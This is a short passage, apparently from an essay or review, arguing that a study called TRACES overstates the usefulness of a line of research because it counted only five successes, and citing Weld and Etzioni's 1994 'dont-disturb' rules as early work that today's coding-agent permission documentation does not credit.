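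TRACES supports the case for the theory less than it first appears to, because it started from five successes and worked backward. It didn't count the research that led nowhere, so it can't show how likely a given line of work is to prove useful. One earlier attempt at the same problem, Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper on `dont-disturb` rules, has already had 30 years to influence practice, but the documentation for today's coding agents traces none of their similar permission rules to it.
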